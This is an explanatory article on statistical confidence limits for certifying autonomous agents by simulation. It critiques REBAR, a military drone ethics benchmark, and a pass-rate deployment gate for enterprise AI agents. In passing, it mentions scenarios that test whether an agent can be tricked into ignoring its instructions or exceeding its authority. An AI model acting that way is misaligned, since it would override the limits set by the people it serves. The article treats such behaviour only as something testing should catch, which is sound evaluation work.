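# Confidence limits in simulation-based safety certification of autonomous agents

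## What a confidence limit says about a simulated test

Simulation-based safety certification means running an autonomous agent many times in a computer simulation, scoring each run, and using the scores as evidence that the agent is safe enough to deploy. Engineers use it for drones, self-driving cars, factory robots, spacecraft, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. It is appealing because a simulated crash hurts nobody and a simulator can run thousands of storms in an afternoon. But an agent that gets through 300 simulated runs without a failure isn't necessarily close to perfect. It may fail once in every 150 runs on average, in which case it had about one chance in seven of a clean record. A confidence limit is the standard way to quantify how far luck could account for a good result.

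Here, an agent is the system under test, which chooses its own actions. A trial is one complete run of the agent, scored at the end. An observable is anything the tester measures in a trial. It can be a pass or fail result, such as whether a drone landed without touching anything, or a number, such as the energy the drone used or its distance from the landing pad. If n is the number of trials and k is the number of failures, the pass rate is (n − k)/n, which describes the trials already run.

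The failure probability, p, is the chance that the agent fails in a new trial from the same conditions. Testers can't observe it directly. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) connects p to the data by treating the simulator as a random number generator and each complete run as one draw from it. The same arithmetic then applies however complex the agent is. Testing a thermostat produces a list of passes and failures, and so does testing a neural network that controls a robot hand with twenty degrees of freedom.

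A confidence limit is a bound on p that the tester computes from n and k, using a procedure whose bounds are true at least a stated share of the time. That share is the confidence level, 1 − δ, where δ is the error rate the tester will tolerate. In safety work, testers mostly want an upper limit, such as "p is at most 1%, at 95% confidence".

The pass rate is the share of trials the agent passed, and the confidence limit bounds how often it would fail in more trials of the same kind. Neither number measures how closely those trials resemble the streets, warehouses or weather in which the agent will work.

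### What "95% confidence" means

Jerzy Neyman (1937) set out the theory of confidence limits in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*. The true value is a fixed, unknown number, while the limits vary because they depend on the random sample. The probability therefore applies to the limits before the data are collected. A statistician who always computes 99% limits and asserts that the true value lies between them will be correct in about 99% of cases, even if every case is a different problem. Neyman then asked whether, once a particular sample has given limits of 1 and 2, there is still a 99% probability that the true value lies between them. His answer was "obviously in the negative", because the true value is fixed and either lies between 1 and 2 or does not.

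A 95% confidence limit can be correct for more than 95% of the agents tested and still be wrong for every agent approved. Suppose a company submits 1,000 agents, each with a true failure probability of 6%, to a test of 59 trials. The tester approves any agent with no failures, because 59 trials without a failure put the 95% upper limit just under 5%. About 26 of the agents will pass by luck, since 0.94⁵⁹ is roughly 2.6%, and the tester will wrongly assert that each of them has a failure probability below 5%. The other 974 will fail at least one trial, which puts their limits above 6%, so the limit is correct for 97.4% of the agents tested.

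The confidence level controls how often a bad agent passes the test. It does not determine the share of approved agents that are bad, which also depends on which agents people submit for testing. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the term Fundamental Confidence Fallacy for mistaking the success rate of the procedure for the probability that one observed interval contains the true value. This mistake is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found misreadings of confidence intervals in every population that researchers had examined, including people with long experience. Finding the probability for a single case requires a Bayesian calculation, which also assumes a prior distribution over how good the agent might be.

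Morey and colleagues argue that confidence intervals are a poor tool for reasoning about what one dataset shows, but point out that Neyman instead wanted a rule of behaviour with a controlled error rate. An authority that tests agents year after year can use such a rule, provided its officials don't quote "95%" as the chance that a given car or drone is safe.

### The exact binomial limit

Start with an agent that has passed every trial. If its failure probability is p, it passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For large p a clean record would be a freak result: an agent that fails one time in ten gets through 59 trials with a probability of about 0.2%. Now raise p from zero until the probability of a clean record has dropped to δ, and stop. The stopping point is the upper limit u:

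(1 − u)ⁿ = δ, and therefore u = 1 − δ^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the formula gives these limits.

| Trials, all passed | Upper limit on p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ten trials without a failure are compatible with an agent that fails one time in four. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots, uses ten trials per task and recommends reading its per-task figures only as coarse indicators.

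The last column uses the rule of three, u ≈ 3/n. Taking logarithms of (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n · ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996, and for small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule comes from medicine, where Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with zero complications. They give it for n above 30. With fewer trials it still overestimates u, which is the cautious direction, as the first row of the table shows.

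Comparisons between reports can be misleading if some use one-sided limits and others use two-sided limits. The limits in the table are one-sided, so the whole error rate δ is allotted to the risk of setting the upper limit too low. A two-sided interval also has a lower limit and allots δ/2 to each end. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a two-sided 95% lower limit of 83.2% on the success probability after 20 successes in 20 trials. The one-sided limit for the same data is 86.1%. Certification normally uses one-sided limits because the concern is that an agent may be less safe than claimed.

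When some trials fail, the idea stays the same and the sum gets longer. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, worked out limits for any count, and the exact binomial limit often carries their names. The probability of seeing k or fewer failures in n independent trials is

F(k; n, p) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, i) counts the ways to choose which i trials fail. F falls as p rises. The upper limit is the value of p at which F has fallen to δ, or, in the wording of *Available Guardrails* (2026), the largest error rate consistent with the errors observed. With k = 0 only the term (1 − p)ⁿ survives, which is the clean-record case again. If every trial fails, the limit is 1.

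| Failures | Upper limit after 300 trials (95%) | Trials required for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

Three failures in 300 trials is an observed failure rate of 1%, but the data still can't rule out a true rate of 2.5%. A 1% limit requires 299 trials if there are no failures and 473 if there is one. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance. If the tester starts with 299, sees a failure, and keeps adding trials until the limit drops below 1%, the agent gets several chances to pass by luck, and the real error rate rises above δ.

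Checking a target does not require solving for the limit. *Available Guardrails* proves that the limit is at or below a target exactly when F, computed at the target, is at or below δ.

The procedure is right at least 1 − δ of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a short proof for a lower limit on success, and the same argument works for an upper limit on failure. For any fixed true failure probability p, the upper limit falls below p only when the failure count k is so low that F(k; n, p) is less than δ. Let k* be the highest such count. The limit is then wrong only if the agent produces k* or fewer failures, which has probability F(k*; n, p), and this is less than δ by the choice of k*. If no count is low enough, the limit cannot fall below p. The argument does not require n to be large.

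Failures come in whole numbers, so F changes in jumps and is usually somewhat below δ. With the 6% agents and 59 trials, the error rate was 2.6% instead of the permitted 5%. Critics of the method object mainly to this gap. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and, for small samples, prefer either an approximate interval due to Edwin Wilson or a Bayesian one. But they make an exception for anyone who must never fall below the stated level, as is the case for a certifier. Some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). The criticism also applies less to the one-sided limit than to the two-sided interval, because, as Vincent and colleagues note, no method can improve on the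 one-sided limit without deliberately adding randomness to the calculation.

### Numerical scores and the standard error

For the many observables that are numbers, the spread of the scores matters as well as the number of trials. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance of a score from the mean, and its square root, σ, is the standard deviation. When trials are independent, their variances add, so the sum of n scores has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. Its square root, σ/√n, is the standard error, the typical distance between the average of n trials and the true mean.

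An approximate 95% interval is the observed average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard deviation σ estimated from the trials. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses this formula and distinguishes the standard deviation, which measures how much individual runs differ and doesn't shrink with more trials, from the interval, which shows how precisely the average has been estimated. Tables of results often blur this distinction.

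Suppose the distance by which a simulated rover misses its target has a standard deviation of 4 metres. After 100 trials, the standard error is 0.4 metres and the confidence interval is about ±0.8 metres. Narrowing the interval to ±0.4 metres takes 400 trials, because the standard error is σ/√n and halving it requires four times as many trials. If the agent is more erratic and the standard deviation doubles, the same precision also takes four times as many trials. These intervals apply only to the average miss. A rover can have a tight interval around a mean miss of 2 metres and still occasionally miss by 40, so setting limits on rare, serious misses requires other methods.

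The same method works for pass-or-fail tests if a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. If the probability of a pass is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, and the standard error over n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). *RoboLab* reports that in its own tests, a success rate near 50% has an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points after 10 trials and about ±10 after 100. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, also estimates that an interval of ±10 points requires about 100 real trials.

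The limit shrinks faster when the agent has passed every trial. By the rule of three, it is then proportional to 1/n, so halving it takes twice as many trials rather than four times as many, as long as the agent keeps passing. This is because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches zero.

### Where the normal approximation breaks down

The factor 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent trials has an approximately normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The approximation is decent when n is large and the pass rate is middling, but safety tests have failure rates near 0%, where the approximation is worst.

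When k = 0, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and ten trials without a failure appear to prove that the agent never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make this point about tests of language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, and add that the interval can extend outside the possible range. For example, *RoboLab*'s ±19 points for 10 trials at a 90% success rate, taken literally, runs from 71% to 109%.

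Adding trials doesn't always make a confidence interval more likely to contain the true value. Brown and colleagues computed how often a nominal 95% interval does so when the true probability is 0.5%, and found 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all samples. The upper end of their interval is 0.5006% at 591 trials, just above the true value, and 0.4997% at 592, just below it. Another 5% or so of samples contain no failures, and their intervals miss the true value at both sizes. Nearly all these errors make the agent look safer than it is.

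Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of small test results from models of known accuracy, and at 100 questions the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This may understate the problem for safety tests, where accuracies are close to 0 or 1, because the simulated accuracies were drawn evenly from that range and most were far from either end. For general use, they recommend the Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies without looking inside them, uses the exact binomial limit because that limit's guarantee holds for every number of trials and every true failure probability.

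### Three assumptions behind every limit

Every limit in the tables, even one called "exact", depends on three assumptions: the trials are independent, they come from the conditions of use, and the simulator is faithful. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct.

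Independence means that the outcome of one trial does not change the probability of failure in the next. It is the easiest of the three to arrange in a simulator, but it is also easy to lose. *CORE-RL* resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each trial. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial robot tasks, each job starts from whatever state the previous jobs left behind, and the paper warns that counting jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. Its remedy is to count whole runs or to model the dependence explicitly. *Physical AI* points out that physical trials have the same problem when they share an operator or a setup.

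Counting repeated trials as independent can make the upper limit on the failure rate far too low. If 300 failure-free trials consist of 10 random scenes, each replayed 30 times with an agent that does the same thing every time, n is 10 and the upper limit is 25.9%, rather than the 1% calculated from 300 trials. What counts as a separate trial also depends on the claim. For a claim about objects a robot hand has never encountered, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects, however many times the hand grasps each one. Corrections exist for clustered data, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual one, based on the normal approximation, still gave wrong coverage in small samples.

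A failure probability always depends on the mixture of weather, terrain, traffic and tasks. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), for example, defines a robot's performance as an average over a stated distribution of real environments. A confidence limit from a simulated test is valid only for the mixture from which the tester draws trials. If an agent fails in 0.1% of calm trials and 10% of stormy ones, and storms make up 1% of the simulated trials, its failure probability in the test is about 0.2%. If the same agent is deployed where storms occur a fifth of the time, its failure probability is about 2.1%, roughly ten times higher.

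Finally, even with the right mixture of conditions, the simulated physics, sensors and other road users may behave differently from real ones. The resulting difference in the agent's performance is called the sim-to-real gap. Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator exactly represents the randomness the robot will meet, but they concede that this never quite holds. Running the trials on the physical robot avoids the problem, but those trials are more expensive.

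Running more simulations does not correct a wrong mixture or a wrong simulator. It only brings the limit closer to the simulated agent's failure probability under the simulated conditions. A car that completes a million simulated drives without a crash has an upper limit of 0.0003% per drive, but if the simulator has no model of ice, that limit applies only to roads without ice.

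## A drone benchmark that calls its pass rate a confidence value

The Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness (REBAR) tests in simulation whether an autonomous military system behaves ethically and legally. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark works and tries it on a drone that searches for targets. For each behaviour, the benchmark gives a score, which depends on how difficult the trials were, and a "confidence value", which is the share of trials the drone passed. The confidence value is a pass rate, not a confidence limit, so it doesn't reflect the number of trials. A drone that passes its only trial gets 100%, and so does one that passes all of a thousand trials, but the 95% lower confidence limit on the probability of a pass is 5% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

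DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the work. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), proposed "Autonomy Readiness Levels", modelled on the Technology Readiness Levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to grade a technology's maturity. The agency chose autonomous weapons as the test case because it expected them to be the hardest. DARPA (2024) then announced seven contracts, and the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". One contract, worth $3.9 million, went to a team led by the software company Kitware, whose principal investigator co-wrote REBAR. Kitware (2024) promised to test systems on hundreds of simulated scenarios and produce a "robust estimate" of how ethical they are.

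### From principles to observables

REBAR starts from five principles that the Department of Defense (DoD) has adopted for its use of AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational test agencies to evaluate AI-enabled and autonomous systems against the same five principles.

A flight log doesn't directly show whether a drone was "responsible", so Diller and colleagues break each principle down in steps. They divide a principle into key attributes, which are testable criteria such as object detection. They divide each key attribute into behaviours, such as detecting the objects that matter to the task, and each behaviour into observables, such as detecting one specific vehicle, which a program can check against the simulator's records. For the search drone, the five principles led to 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours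 and 135 observables. These form a network because one key attribute can count towards several principles.

Every observable has a threshold that turns a measurement into a pass or a fail. In the paper's example, the drone passes "classifying vehicles" if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it. A detection counts only if the vision software gives it a confidence score of at least 0.35. This score uses "confidence" in yet another sense, as the software's own rating of one detection in one image.

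To produce the trials, a user describes a mission in ordinary language, and a program built on a large language model converts the description into simulator settings. Brackets, as in "[1,2] vehicles [20-40] meters away", mark what may vary. A second program generates up to tens of thousands of variants, and the drone's software flies each one in Falcon, a photorealistic simulator.

Other teams in the programme score the same principles differently. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a score made up of a number for legal compliance and an optional letter for ethical conduct beyond the law. A 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means that it meets the legal minimum. The researchers want commanders to be able to deploy a weapon with "justified confidence". But the score doesn't show how many simulated missions it is based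 on, so a commander would need that information separately.

### How REBAR rates the difficulty of a trial

A pass in clear weather should count for less than a pass in a storm. REBAR therefore rates each trial for difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100. For every observable, the test designers list the factors that make it harder and assign a rating to each setting. These are some of the ratings in the paper's example for vehicle detection:

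| Difficulty rating | Hours from solar noon | Rain level | Fog level | Altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 m |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 1,100 m |
| 30 | 1.78 | 2 | 2 | 1,700 m |
| 50 | 3.56 | 4 | 4 | 2,900 m |
| 100 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6,000 m |

A trial's difficulty is the lowest of its ratings. For a flight five hours from noon, at 3,000 metres, with rain at level 1 and fog at level 2, the ratings in this table are about 66 for the hour, about 51 for the altitude, 30 for the fog and 20 for the rain, so the difficulty is 20. Swapping the rain and fog levels leaves the difficulty at 20, but the lowest rating is then the fog's. Many different configurations can therefore share a handful of difficulty levels.

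Diller and colleagues call this the Principle of Minimal Ethical Difficulty. They argue that a success can certify an agent only up to the least demanding part of the trial. A drone that finds a truck from 3,000 metres in light rain hasn't shown that it can do so in heavy rain, so the altitude shouldn't earn it a high overall rating.

The ratings are judgements, for example that level 4 fog is as hard as flying at 2,900 metres, and users can change the table. A different table would give the same drone a different score on the same trials. The confidence value for all the trials together would stay the same, but the value at each level could change because trials would move between levels.

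### Recomputing the two-run example

The paper works through two runs of an imaginary key attribute with two behaviours. The first behaviour depends on two observables, with difficulties of 30 and 80, and the second depends on one, with a difficulty of 50. Each observable the agent passes scores its difficulty, and any it fails are left out of the calculation. A behaviour's score is the lowest score among its passed observables, and the key attribute's score is the lowest among its behaviours.

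| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observable of difficulty 30 | pass | fail |
| Observable of difficulty 80 | pass | pass |
| Observable of difficulty 50 | pass | pass |
| Score of the first behaviour | 30 | 80 |
| Score of the second behaviour | 50 | 50 |
| Score of the key attribute | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence value of the key attribute | 3/3 = 100% | 2/3 = 66.7% |

The final score is 40, the average of 30 and 50. The final confidence value is 83.3%, the average of 100% and 66.7%.

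The agent did worse in the second run but got a higher score, because failing the easiest observable removed the 30 from the calculation and left 50 as the lowest score. If it had also failed the observable of difficulty 50, it would have scored 80, with a confidence value of 33%. Ranking by score alone therefore places an agent that always fails the easiest observable here, with a score of 50, above one that always passes everything, with a score of 30.

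Diller and colleagues point out this effect in their example. They write that they chose the method because it tracks successes and failures independently at each level, while "providing statistical significance to confidence levels across repeated simulation runs". The first reason is fair, since a reader who looks at both numbers can see that the higher score came with a failure. The second doesn't hold for the confidence value as they define it, because an average of 83.3% looks the same after two runs as after two thousand.

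The paper's formula also does not match its example. The formula gives the fraction of a node's direct children that have a score. The key attribute's children are the two behaviours, and both still have a score in the second run, so the formula gives 2/2, or 100%, and the failure does not show at that level. The example counts observables instead, which gives 2/3. Anyone who implements REBAR would do better to follow the example.

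Even then, averaging can hide a serious fault. If a key attribute has ten observables and the agent always fails the same one but passes the other nine, the attribute's confidence value is 90%, whether the failed observable concerns a lost log entry or an injured bystander. The effect is stronger near the top of the network, where one principle may draw on dozens of observables. Faults are therefore easier to see at the lower levels, and Diller and colleagues do present their drone's results by key attribute.

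Real scores also include partial credit, equal to four points multiplied by the margin by which the agent beat the threshold. In a trial of difficulty 30 with a 50% threshold, a drone that detects a vehicle in 75% of frames scores 30 + 4 × 0.25 = 31. Partial credit makes the published scores differ slightly from the difficulty ratings, but it does not affect the confidence value.

### What happened to the search drone

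The agent in the experiment is a quadrotor that scans an area for military assets, such as a mobile radar, and reports them. Its software receives rough locations, priorities and the age of each piece of intelligence, and decides where to look first. The quadrotor flies there, sweeps the area in parallel lines, and marks a target once certain conditions hold.

In their experiment, Diller and colleagues varied the direction of approach, how well the targets were concealed, how many civilians were present and how near they were. They generated 215 configurations, which fell into 12 difficulty levels, and plotted the results for eight of the levels and five key attributes. The experiment did not use the rain and fog table, which only illustrates the method.

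The drone classified civilians and enemies well, detected other objects well, and usually accomplished its mission. But its confidence value was low, even at low difficulty levels, for the key attribute that required it not to mark targets near bystanders. Diller and colleagues conclude that the drone "should not be deployed in areas likely to have civilian bystanders".

This is a sensible recommendation, and the drone's rules for marking targets strengthen the case for it. The conditions the paper lists are a sufficiently confident detection, several observations from different viewpoints, and the same label in consecutive frames. None of them depends on who is nearby. A drone with only those rules could correctly recognise a civilian and still mark the vehicle next to them, which fits the pattern of high scores for classification and low scores for restraint. A test that measured only mission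 success would have missed this problem.

### Adding the missing limits

The drone's good results need more careful interpretation than its bad one. The 215 configurations average about 18 per difficulty level. If the drone passed all 18 trials at a level, its confidence value would be 100%. But the exact binomial method gives a 95% lower limit on its pass probability of 0.05^(1/18), or 85%, so the drone could still be failing about one trial in seven at that level.

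The table below shows how much the number of trials matters when the confidence value stays the same.

| Passes | Trials | Confidence value | 95% lower limit on pass probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 22% |
| 18 | 18 | 100% | 85% |
| 215 | 215 | 100% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 6 | 83.3% | 42% |
| 15 | 18 | 83.3% | 62% |
| 150 | 180 | 83.3% | 78% |

In the two-run example, the agent passed two of the observables in both runs, so each has a confidence value of 100% and a lower limit of 22%. The third, with one pass in two runs, has a lower limit of 2.5%. The overall 83.3% comes from five passes in six checks, made on only two flights. Checks from the same flight share the same weather, route and camera, so the 42% limit in the fourth row of the table, which assumes six independent trials, doesn't apply.

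A tester who wants a limit for a whole key attribute can count a run as a pass if the agent passed every observable in it, and as a failure otherwise. The example then has one pass in two runs, and the limit is 2.5% again. This rule is stricter than REBAR's average and prevents successes from masking a single recurring failure.

Rejecting a drone takes far fewer trials than approving one. If, hypothetically, the drone had refrained from marking targets near bystanders in only 6 of 18 trials, the 95% upper limit on its pass probability would be 55%, low enough to justify keeping it away from towns. Showing a pass probability of at least 99% at each of the 12 levels would take 299 failure-free trials per level, or 3,588 in total, nearly 17 times as many as the experiment had. REBAR's software can generate tens of thousands of variants, so the obstacle would be computing time rather than a lack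 of scenarios.

Those calculations assume that the 215 configurations are independent trials, which isn't completely clear. Diller and colleagues describe them as unique combinations from a table of settings, but the table lists four directions of approach, two levels of concealment, three civilian densities and three civilian distances, which makes only 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations. They don't explain the difference. The other configurations may use values between the listed ones or place the objects differently, in which case they are new trials. If instead they repeated the same 72 scenes and the drone behaved identically each time, each level would have about six distinct trials, and the lower limit after a perfect record would fall from 85% to 61%.

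REBAR also chooses its variants by design of experiments, a family of methods for covering many combinations of settings efficiently. This is a good way to find faults, but the mix of variants needn't resemble real missions, so a confidence limit calculated from the pooled trials may not apply to those missions.

The DARPA programme that funded the work also uses plain ratios. Its target for "repeatability", the share of similar scenarios in which a benchmark returns the correct readiness level, was 68% in the first phase and 95% in the second. In DARPA's example, which uses 50 scenarios, a benchmark that was correct in 48 would meet the 95% target with a ratio of 96%, but the 95% lower confidence limit is only 88%. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets a higher standard than its agency DARPA does. It recommends statistical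 analysis that ensures "uncertainty is properly quantified", and notes that department regulations require such techniques.

### The minimum rule and failures in fog

REBAR's minimum rule treats passes conservatively. In a trial with a difficulty of 20, every factor is rated 20 or more. If harder settings never help the drone, it should do at least as well when every factor is exactly 20, so a lower limit on the pass rate from trials rated 20 is safe to quote for that easier case. That assumption is plausible for rain and fog but less certain for altitude, because a low-flying drone sees each vehicle in more detail but for a shorter time.

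On the vehicle-detection table, a flight in the thickest fog, at 6,000 metres and eight hours from noon, has a difficulty of 10 if it isn't raining. A flight at noon, at 500 metres, in perfectly clear air has the same difficulty. If the drone misses the vehicle on the foggy flight, REBAR therefore records a failure at the easiest level.

Two hypothetical drones each fly 18 trials at difficulty level 10, nine in clear weather and nine in thick fog. The first passes every clear trial and fails every foggy one, while the second fails about half the trials in each condition. Both have a confidence value of 50% at that level, but the first may be fine on clear days, while the second isn't fit to fly in any weather. The difficulty level alone can't distinguish them, but a tester who has kept each trial's settings can do so by computing separate confidence limits for clear weather and fog.

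The same problem affects the result about bystanders. Under the minimum rule, a trial with civilians right beside the target could get a low difficulty rating because some other factor was easy. Diller and colleagues take the low confidence values at low difficulty as a sign that the drone fails even when the task is easy, but that claim would need a breakdown by factor. The rating problem doesn't undermine their advice to keep the drone away from bystanders, since the drone failed in either case.

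The rule could do more harm in mission planning. If a commander also rates tomorrow's flight by its easiest factor, a dry night with thick fog gets a 10, and a drone that has passed only in clear daylight at level 10 appears to qualify. To ensure that no factor on the mission is harder than it was in the tests, the commander would have to rate the mission by its hardest factor and compare that rating with the lowest one in the trials.

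### What the simulator leaves out

All of the drone's trials took place in Falcon. DARPA conceded in its call that synthetic data can't fully reproduce real sensor data, but argued that the programme was more about how weapons reason through ethical situations than how well they recognise objects. REBAR lets testers replace the drone's vision software with detections supplied by the simulator, either perfect or deliberately degraded, to find out whether a failure came from the drone's perception or its decision-making.

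The sim-to-real gap probably matters less for the bystander result than for the others. If the drone's rules don't account for bystanders in the simulator, better cameras won't change that. But the drone's high classification scores depend on how closely Falcon's images resemble what a real camera would record through haze or glare. DARPA's plan for the second phase included calibrating the simulators against field data. The Department of Defense advises testers to compare the variability of simulated and live results as well as their averages, and to use simulation to complement live testing rather than replace it.

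Diller and colleagues name two main limitations of their work. First, breaking down the principles and writing the programs that read the simulator's logs takes a lot of work from people who understand both robotics and the particular mission. Generative AI might automate some of this, they say, but grounding the models remains difficult. Second, simulation can't measure some things, including whether the drone's hardware kill switch works and whether the drone can withstand physical tampering. The kill switch is directly relevant to the principle that a system should be governable, which requires that people can disengage or deactivate it when it misbehaves.

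## Approving software agents on a simulated pass rate

Companies are starting to use software agents for work such as screening bank customers and assessing insurance claims. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose a deployment gate based on an agent's pass rate in simulation. The gate approves an agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios, rejects one that passes fewer than 80%, and requires an authorised person's approval for any agent in between.

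A "Trust Certificate" records the verdict, the scenarios and their results, and a digital signature ties it to one version of the agent. Any change to the agent's code, its underlying model or the rules it was tested on cancels the certificate. The gate would run in the infrastructure beneath the agents so that application code couldn't bypass it. The gate is only a design so far, and the experiments cover only the scenarios and the language model that judges the results.

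Like REBAR's confidence value, the verdict doesn't depend on the number of trials. Tuan and Sanyal want agents with more autonomy to be tested in more scenarios and held to a higher threshold, but they don't set a minimum number.

### Where the scenarios come from

The scenarios come from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts, measures and regulations. For each regulation, the method produces at least two scenarios, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should catch a violation. A rule with a numerical threshold, such as a duty to report transactions above $10,000, also gets cases just above and just below the threshold. Other scenarios test whether the agent can calculate business figures, or whether it can be tricked into ignoring its instructions or exceeding its authority.

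In a pilot study, Tuan and Sanyal compared this method with three simpler ones. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, different amounts of information and had it write suites of 30 scenarios for five combinations of industry and country, such as US healthcare and Vietnamese banking. Each method produced three suites per combination, for a total of 60 suites and 1,800 scenarios. A judge, also Claude Sonnet 4, checked the suites against 125 requirements taken from laws and regulations. It also checked whether the suites exposed 25 faults that the researchers had planted in agents.

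| Information given to the model | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected in runs |
|---|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Plus personas and scenario types | 33% | 53% |
| Plus text excerpts from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| Plus the structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology gave significantly better coverage than the personas, but not than the other two methods. The differences in fault detection weren't significant. When the experiment was repeated with two other models, for 5,400 scenarios in all, the ontology again gave better coverage than the personas.

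These results are a reason for caution about any pass rate from such a suite. The design calls for scenarios that cover at least 95% of the applicable requirements, but the best method averaged about half. An agent could therefore pass every scenario without being tested on the other half. The size of the suites may explain part of the shortfall, since 30 scenarios can cover only 15 regulations at two scenarios each. But the ontology suites also missed 60% of the planted faults, so an agent can have a serious defect and still score well.

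The judge is another source of error. If an agent's true pass rate is 90% and the judge overlooks half of the failures, the recorded pass rate is 95% and the gate approves the agent. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that they haven't yet calibrated the judge against human experts, and that the same author designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform. Tuan and Sanyal call the 80% and 95% thresholds illustrative because they haven't calibrated them against incidents in real deployments. They report that no agent in the pilot reached 95%.

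### Nineteen passes out of twenty

Suppose the scenarios are independent draws from the agent's future work and the judge makes no mistakes. An agent that passes 19 of 20 has a pass rate of exactly 95%, so the gate approves it. The exact binomial method sets the probability of 19 or more passes to 5% and solves for the lower limit, q:

q²⁰ + 20 · q¹⁹ · (1 − q) = 0.05, which gives q = 78.4%.

The gate is meant to reject agents with a pass rate below 80%, but this result earns approval without ruling out a true pass probability below that threshold. Agents that belong in the middle band are approved far more often than those that should be rejected. An agent with a true pass probability of 90% has a 39% chance of passing at least 19 of 20 scenarios and skipping human review.

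The gate approves every agent in this table:

| Passes | Scenarios | Pass rate | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | 95% | 78.4% |
| 29 | 30 | 96.7% | 85.1% |
| 30 | 30 | 100% | 90.5% |
| 59 | 59 | 100% | 95.0% |
| 95 | 100 | 95% | 89.8% |
| 950 | 1,000 | 95% | 93.7% |

Even a perfect score on 30 scenarios, the size of the suites in the pilot, leaves the lower limit well short of 95%. Reaching 95% takes 59 passes without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%. With one failure it takes 93 scenarios, and with two it takes 124. An agent that keeps passing exactly 95% of scenarios never gets there, because the lower limit is always below the observed rate. An agent would therefore have to be noticeably better than 95% to pass a gate that required a lower limit of 95%, and some such agents would still fail by bad luck.

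A single threshold also gives every failure the same weight, as REBAR's averages do. Tuan and Sanyal list safety properties that must hold every time an agent runs, such as never telling a customer about a suspicious-activity report the bank has filed on them. An agent that breaks this rule in one scenario out of 20 still has a pass rate of 95%. It would be better to count such violations separately and require none. Even then, if an agent had no violations in ten such scenarios, the upper limit on its violation rate would be 25.9%.

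The paper also proposes stronger checks for later, including one called probabilistic bounded model checking. This check requires a safety property to hold with probability at least 1 − δ across an agent's possible runs of bounded length, which the paper describes as holding "with confidence 1 − δ". Here δ is the failure probability the tester will accept, not the error rate of a confidence limit. A tester who estimates the failure probability from a sample of runs still has to choose that error rate.

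### Why repeating a scenario is not the same as adding one

A tester who runs 20 scenarios three times each to reach 59 trials learns only about those 20 scenarios. The repeats do provide some information, because an agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request.

Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent for screening new customers at a Vietnamese bank in "shadow mode", alongside the bank's real work. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese ones. Rerunning a case whose name the rule handled properly would never have revealed the fault. The bank would have to test more names to find out how often the fault affects the results.

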